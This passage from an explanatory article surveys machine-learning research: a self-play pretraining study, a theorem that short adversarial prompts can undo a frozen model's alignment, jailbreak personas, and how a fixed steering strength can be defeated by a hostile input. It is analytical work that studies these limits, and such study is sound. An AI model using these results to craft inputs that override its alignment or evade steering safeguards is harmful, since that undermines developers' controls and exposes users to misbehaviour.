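Here θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_half is its weights halfway through the training so far, so at round 512 θ_half is the weights from round 256. The gradient g gives the direction of weight change that would most increase the learner's error on this output, and P is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. Without P, the expression would be roughly the change in the learner's error on this output since the halfway point. The expression is small for an output the learner has already mastered, because the gradient is close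 to zero. It is also small for noise, because the gradient has no consistent relation to the direction in which the weights have moved. The researchers chose this formula after trying several at small scale, and they have no proof that it is the best one.

They then tested the learner on real data, with no further training. Its error fell along a power law as they spent more computing power C on self-play:

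L(C) = E + A·C^(−b).

E is a floor that more computing cannot lower, and b measures how fast the error approaches it. For web text b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Cowsik and colleagues compared their exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data:

| Test data | Exponent with self-play | Exponent with direct training |
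|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio | 0.141–0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponent describes only how quickly the error approaches its floor. The floor is higher for a model that has never seen a fact about the world, so these figures do not mean that self-play works as well as real data. The fits are also loose. One of the two image exponents is more than twice the other, although both come from the same kind of pictures in different byte encodings, and the researchers found that the encoding made no appreciable difference to performance.

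Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what a model learns into general patterns, such as copying and nesting, and facts about a particular world. Self-play can supply only the patterns. If the supply of patterns grows as a power of the computing used, the error follows a power law. This is a sensible way to think about the results, but it derives the power law for the error by assuming one for the supply of patterns.

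Comparisons with two other kinds of artificial data support the method more firmly. A learner trained on programs drawn at random from the same language improved much more slowly, so it matters which programs the generator produces. Another learner trained on strings from random grammars, a hand-designed source with the nested structure of human language. It did better than self-play on text and code, which suit that source, but worse on images, music and speech, so self-play's advantage is its breadth.

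By round 512 the generator had also written a program that produces the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, with values wrapping around to 0 after 255). Random choice would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. They have not yet tested whether such sequences are what helps the learner with real data.

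All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the smallest GPT-2. The researchers also used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. No network trained on that data, but the results for text and DNA are less independent than those for images and audio.

In his ynet article, Wullman called the study a significant breakthrough and described training without real-world data as a "holy grail" of AI, but he also called the result a proof of feasibility. The paper calls it "an initial proof-of-concept", and its authors say they do not see the method as a replacement for natural data.

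They do suggest using it as a first stage before ordinary training. In one experiment, a model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. The two ended up much closer in quality than they had started, so most of the benefit was faster learning. These counts exclude the computation used for self-play, which would be worthwhile only if developers reused the same starting model many times.

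## Limits on aligning a language model

Levine, Wies and Shashua developed a theory of why in-context learning works. With Yotam Wolf and others, they then used it to argue that some inputs can undo a model's alignment. In their next paper, they studied a possible remedy with drawbacks, called steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations while it runs.

### How an input picks out a task

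In-context learning is puzzling because a list of solved examples doesn't look much like the text a model was trained on. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat the training text as a mixture of many unlabelled tasks. A model that has learned the mixture has already learned the tasks, and it uses the examples only to identify which one applies. If each example is five times as probable under the right task as under a rival, ten independent examples are together 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as probable under the right task.

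They prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and confidence. The proof assumes that every task makes up some minimum share of the training text, that the tasks differ enough from each other, and that the right answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives. It also assumes that no token ever has zero probability and that passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent. The result holds even if the answers in the examples are randomly wrong, which agrees with earlier experiments where random answers hardly hurt performance. It does not cover tasks absent from the training text, although models can sometimes learn those from examples too.

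### Bad behaviour in a frozen model

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to good and bad behaviour instead of tasks. The conference version appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning venue. They assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the sentences it produces, either with no input or after a particular one. If 99% of its sentences score +1 and 1% score −1, the expectation is 0.98.

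The theory then splits the model's probability distribution P into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

The weight α is the ill-behaved part's share before the model receives any input. The input then changes both parts' shares, just as examples change the shares of different tasks.

The main theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero, however small. The ill-behaved part must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two parts must also stay distinguishable, by at least an amount β per sentence. (The measure is the KL divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one probability distribution differs from another.) If all three hold, then for any ε above zero some input brings the whole model's behaviour expectation below γ + ε, and this input needs no more than

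(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a weight of one in a million gives a length of about 3.5 sentences, and a weight of one in a trillion gives about 6.3. Making the bad part a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences.

Some common safeguards only increase the length of the prompt a hostile user needs to make the model misbehave. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a fixed instruction to behave well adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies partly offset the hostile user's text, so the user needs more of it in total. Generating n answers and returning the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is about 0.9 for 100 answers and β = 5.

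### Tests with stand-ins

No known method can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They started from Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They fine-tuned copies of it to show the bad side of one behaviour at a time. The two behaviours, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", came from an existing set of test statements.

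As the inputs grew longer, the chat model's predictions converged on those of the ill-behaved copy, and its behaviour expectation became negative. For agreeableness, the researchers fitted a curve to the early measurements and estimated that this would happen at about three sentences, close to what they observed. A default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

This fits the theory, but the stand-ins make it a loose test. The researchers used the same chat model as the well-behaved part when they estimated β and as the whole model when they measured convergence. In the theory these differ, because the whole model converges to the ill-behaved part while the well-behaved part stays distinct from it. Llama 2 is also several generations behind current models.

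The researchers also ran the experiment on the original Llama 2 13B, which had no alignment training, and estimated a β five times smaller. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and perhaps easier to reach as a result. By the formula, if β rose fivefold, a bad behaviour's weight of one in a hundred would have to fall to one in ten billion or less to keep the required length the same. The estimates of β could be misleading, since a fine-tuned copy may differ from the chat model in style as well as in the behaviour of interest.

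### Whether real models split this way

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a model is a mixture with an ill-behaved part that stays bad after every possible input. Every model is a mixture in a trivial sense, since one can divide its training text by source and treat each source as a part, but a model can behave badly at times without having a part like this.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that ignores its input and produces a bad sentence 1% of the time. Such a model can always behave badly, but no input makes this more likely. The theorem requires a part of weight α that produces only bad sentences. If the model had one, it would produce any number of bad sentences in a row with a probability of at least α. But the probability of four in a row is one in a hundred million, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the model has no such part.

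Real language models respond to their input, often strongly. Wolf and colleagues cite "jailbreaks", in which users get a chatbot to adopt a malicious persona, as a demonstration of their result. Jailbreaks show that aligned models can misbehave, but they could also work without a permanent ill-behaved part. A model that learned to disregard hostile text, or to return to good behaviour after a lapse, might have no such part. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent good and bad statements in separate clusters, which suggests that the models distinguish the two but doesn't establish that their output is a mixture of the required kind. They leave that question to future work. They also acknowledge that real behaviour is harder to score than their theory assumes, and that their guarantee covers only the next sentence.

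Even where the split holds, the theorem covers only what a frozen model would write. It doesn't limit how well a separate program could check the output and withhold anything harmful. Such a filter can make mistakes, but unlike the system that picks the best of n answers, it can return nothing. The theorem also doesn't apply to training that removes the ill-behaved part completely, though it would be hard to verify that training had done so.

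### What steering gains and what it costs

The 2023 paper recommended methods that control a model while it runs. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) analysed one family of these, called steering methods, in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. To find a steering vector, researchers typically give a model pairs of statements that show opposite behaviours and compare its internal activations. They then multiply the vector by a strength r and add it to the activations at several layers. This takes no further training, and an operator can change r at any time.

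The paper measures alignment on a single query, as the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one. Its first theorem gives a floor:

B(r) ≥ tanh(c·r + artanh(B₀)).

B₀ is the score without steering, and c is a constant that depends on the model and the vector. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and artanh is its inverse.

This follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Adding to an answer's internal score multiplies its relative probability. If steering raises every good answer's score above every bad one's by at least a fixed amount per unit of strength, the odds of a good answer grow exponentially with the strength, r. A starting alignment score of −0.5 means a 25% chance of a good answer, or odds of one to three. With c = 1, a strength of 1 multiplies those odds by at least e², or about 7.4. This raises the chance of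 a good answer to at least 71% and the alignment score to at least 0.42. At a strength of 2, the alignment score is at least about 0.90.

The value of c in the main text is twice the value in the appendix's proof, so if the proof is right, a given model may need twice the strength that the main text implies. The curve has the same shape with either value. It is almost straight near the middle, which is why the paper describes the gain as linear. A model that starts very close to −1 improves slowly at first.

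Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The second theorem gives a ceiling:

p(r) ≤ p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)·a·(1 + k²r²/2)).

Here p₀ is the probability without steering, and k measures how much steering disturbs the scores of unrelated answers. The theorem assumes this disturbance is random, so it raises the scores of some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers those of others. a is the share of the wrong answers' total probability held by the less probable of these two groups, so it is at most one half.

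The square comes from a partial cancellation. Suppose there are two equally likely wrong answers, and steering raises the score of one by x and lowers the other by x. Their combined weight goes from 2 to eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which is about 2 + x² for small x. The linear terms cancel, but the wrong answers still gain overall. Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the penalty term k²r²/2. The table shows both bounds for c = 1, B₀ = −0.5, p₀ = 0.8, a = 0.5 and k = 0.5:

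| Strength r | Alignment score, at least | Penalty term | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.73 |

In this example, most of the alignment gain comes by strength 2, while most of the loss in helpfulness comes later. Wolf and colleagues conclude that moderate steering is worthwhile, but that conclusion depends on the experiments. The theorem only sets a ceiling on helpfulness, which could fall much faster than the ceiling does. Even at zero strength, the ceiling is 0.89 while true helpfulness is 0.8. The ceiling also doesn't always hold. If T answers share most of the probability, it holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten answers and 50% for four.

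### The steering experiments

The researchers steered the original Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. They used 128 pairs of statements to find each vector and measured alignment on 100 harmful requests and 100 racist statements. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score in every case, and the results followed the S-shaped curve.

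The researchers measured helpfulness by giving the steered models programming problems and multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. Performance peaked near zero steering strength and fell roughly along the predicted parabola. At very large strengths, the theory predicts accuracy no better than guessing, or 25% with four options, and the multiple-choice results approached that level. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and they cite similar trends in Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet.

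The helpfulness formula fits the results reasonably well, with k between 0.33 and 0.66. Direct measurements of the disturbance gave 0.1 to 0.4. For the values of p₀ and a in the table, the fitted range of k puts the ceiling at strength 2.5 between 0.77 and 0.86, down from 0.89.

The alignment floor was much less informative. Fitting the curve gave a constant between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements gave only 0.1 to 0.4, or half that if the appendix is right. With the halved values, a model that starts at −0.5 would be guaranteed a minimum score of only −0.40 to −0.05 at strength 2.5. The real models scored higher, which is consistent with a floor, but the theory could not have predicted how much higher. In the test with harmful requests, the curve was also smooth partly because it averaged over requests. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so its answer to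 any one request flipped abruptly, at a strength that varied between requests.

The paper draws the stronger conclusion from the floor that enough steering guarantees a good answer to any hostile input. This requires the vector to separate good answers from bad ones for that input, which an attacker would try to prevent. Wolf and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if a few answers are misclassified, but only up to a limited steering strength. They also cite earlier work in which steering cut the success rate of attacks from 50% to less than 15%.

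An operator who sees the input first can choose a steering strength high enough for it, but if the strength is fixed in advance, an input that pushes the unsteered score close enough to −1 can still defeat the steering. With c = 1 and a strength of 4, the floor drops below zero once the unsteered score is under about −0.9993. A model with a permanently fixed steering vector is itself a frozen model, so the 2023 theorem would apply to it if it still had an ill-behaved part. Steering can avoid that theorem only if the operator adjusts it to the input or if it removes the ill-behaved part, and the loss of helpfulness limits how strong the steering can be.

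### Average results and worst cases

In the similarly titled *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple address the separate question of how much alignment training can raise a model's average reward for a given amount of drift from the original model. The reward scores how well an answer matches people's preferences. Training usually subtracts a drift penalty from the reward, and the best possible gain equals the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences between the original and aligned models in both directions. Developers can estimate this limit from the original model's answers before training.

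In tests on safety and summarisation, picking the best of n answers came close to the limit, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Wolf and colleagues had shown that picking the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the input needed to defeat the method. The Apple paper neither supports nor undermines the 2023 theorem, because a method can be nearly optimal on average and still fail on the worst input.

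### Levine's stated positions

The 2023 paper calls the need for robust alignment methods "pressing". It mentions public calls to halt the development of language models until people better understand how to control them, but takes no position on those calls. Levine signed the paper with an AI21 affiliation when the company was selling access to frozen models of the kind the theorem describes.

He also co-wrote the position paper *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), in which Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that readers cannot interpret a test score correctly without knowing how much the test material overlaps with the training data. In one example, GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. All seven authors give Stanford as their affiliation, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2025.

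Of the 30 developers whose main models the paper covers, nine provided enough information to judge the overlap. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test material. The paper calls for every developer that reports results on a public test to do one or the other. It treats secret tests, newly written tests, attempts to detect overlap from outside and other such alternatives as useful additions that can't replace disclosure.

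Zhang and colleagues do not prescribe a method for measuring overlap. The usual method looks for matching strings of text, which misses translations and paraphrases and counts harmless stock phrases. They point out that overlap is not always a fault. AI21's Jamba-1.5 was among the models that scored zero in their survey, which means only that the developer had not published enough information.
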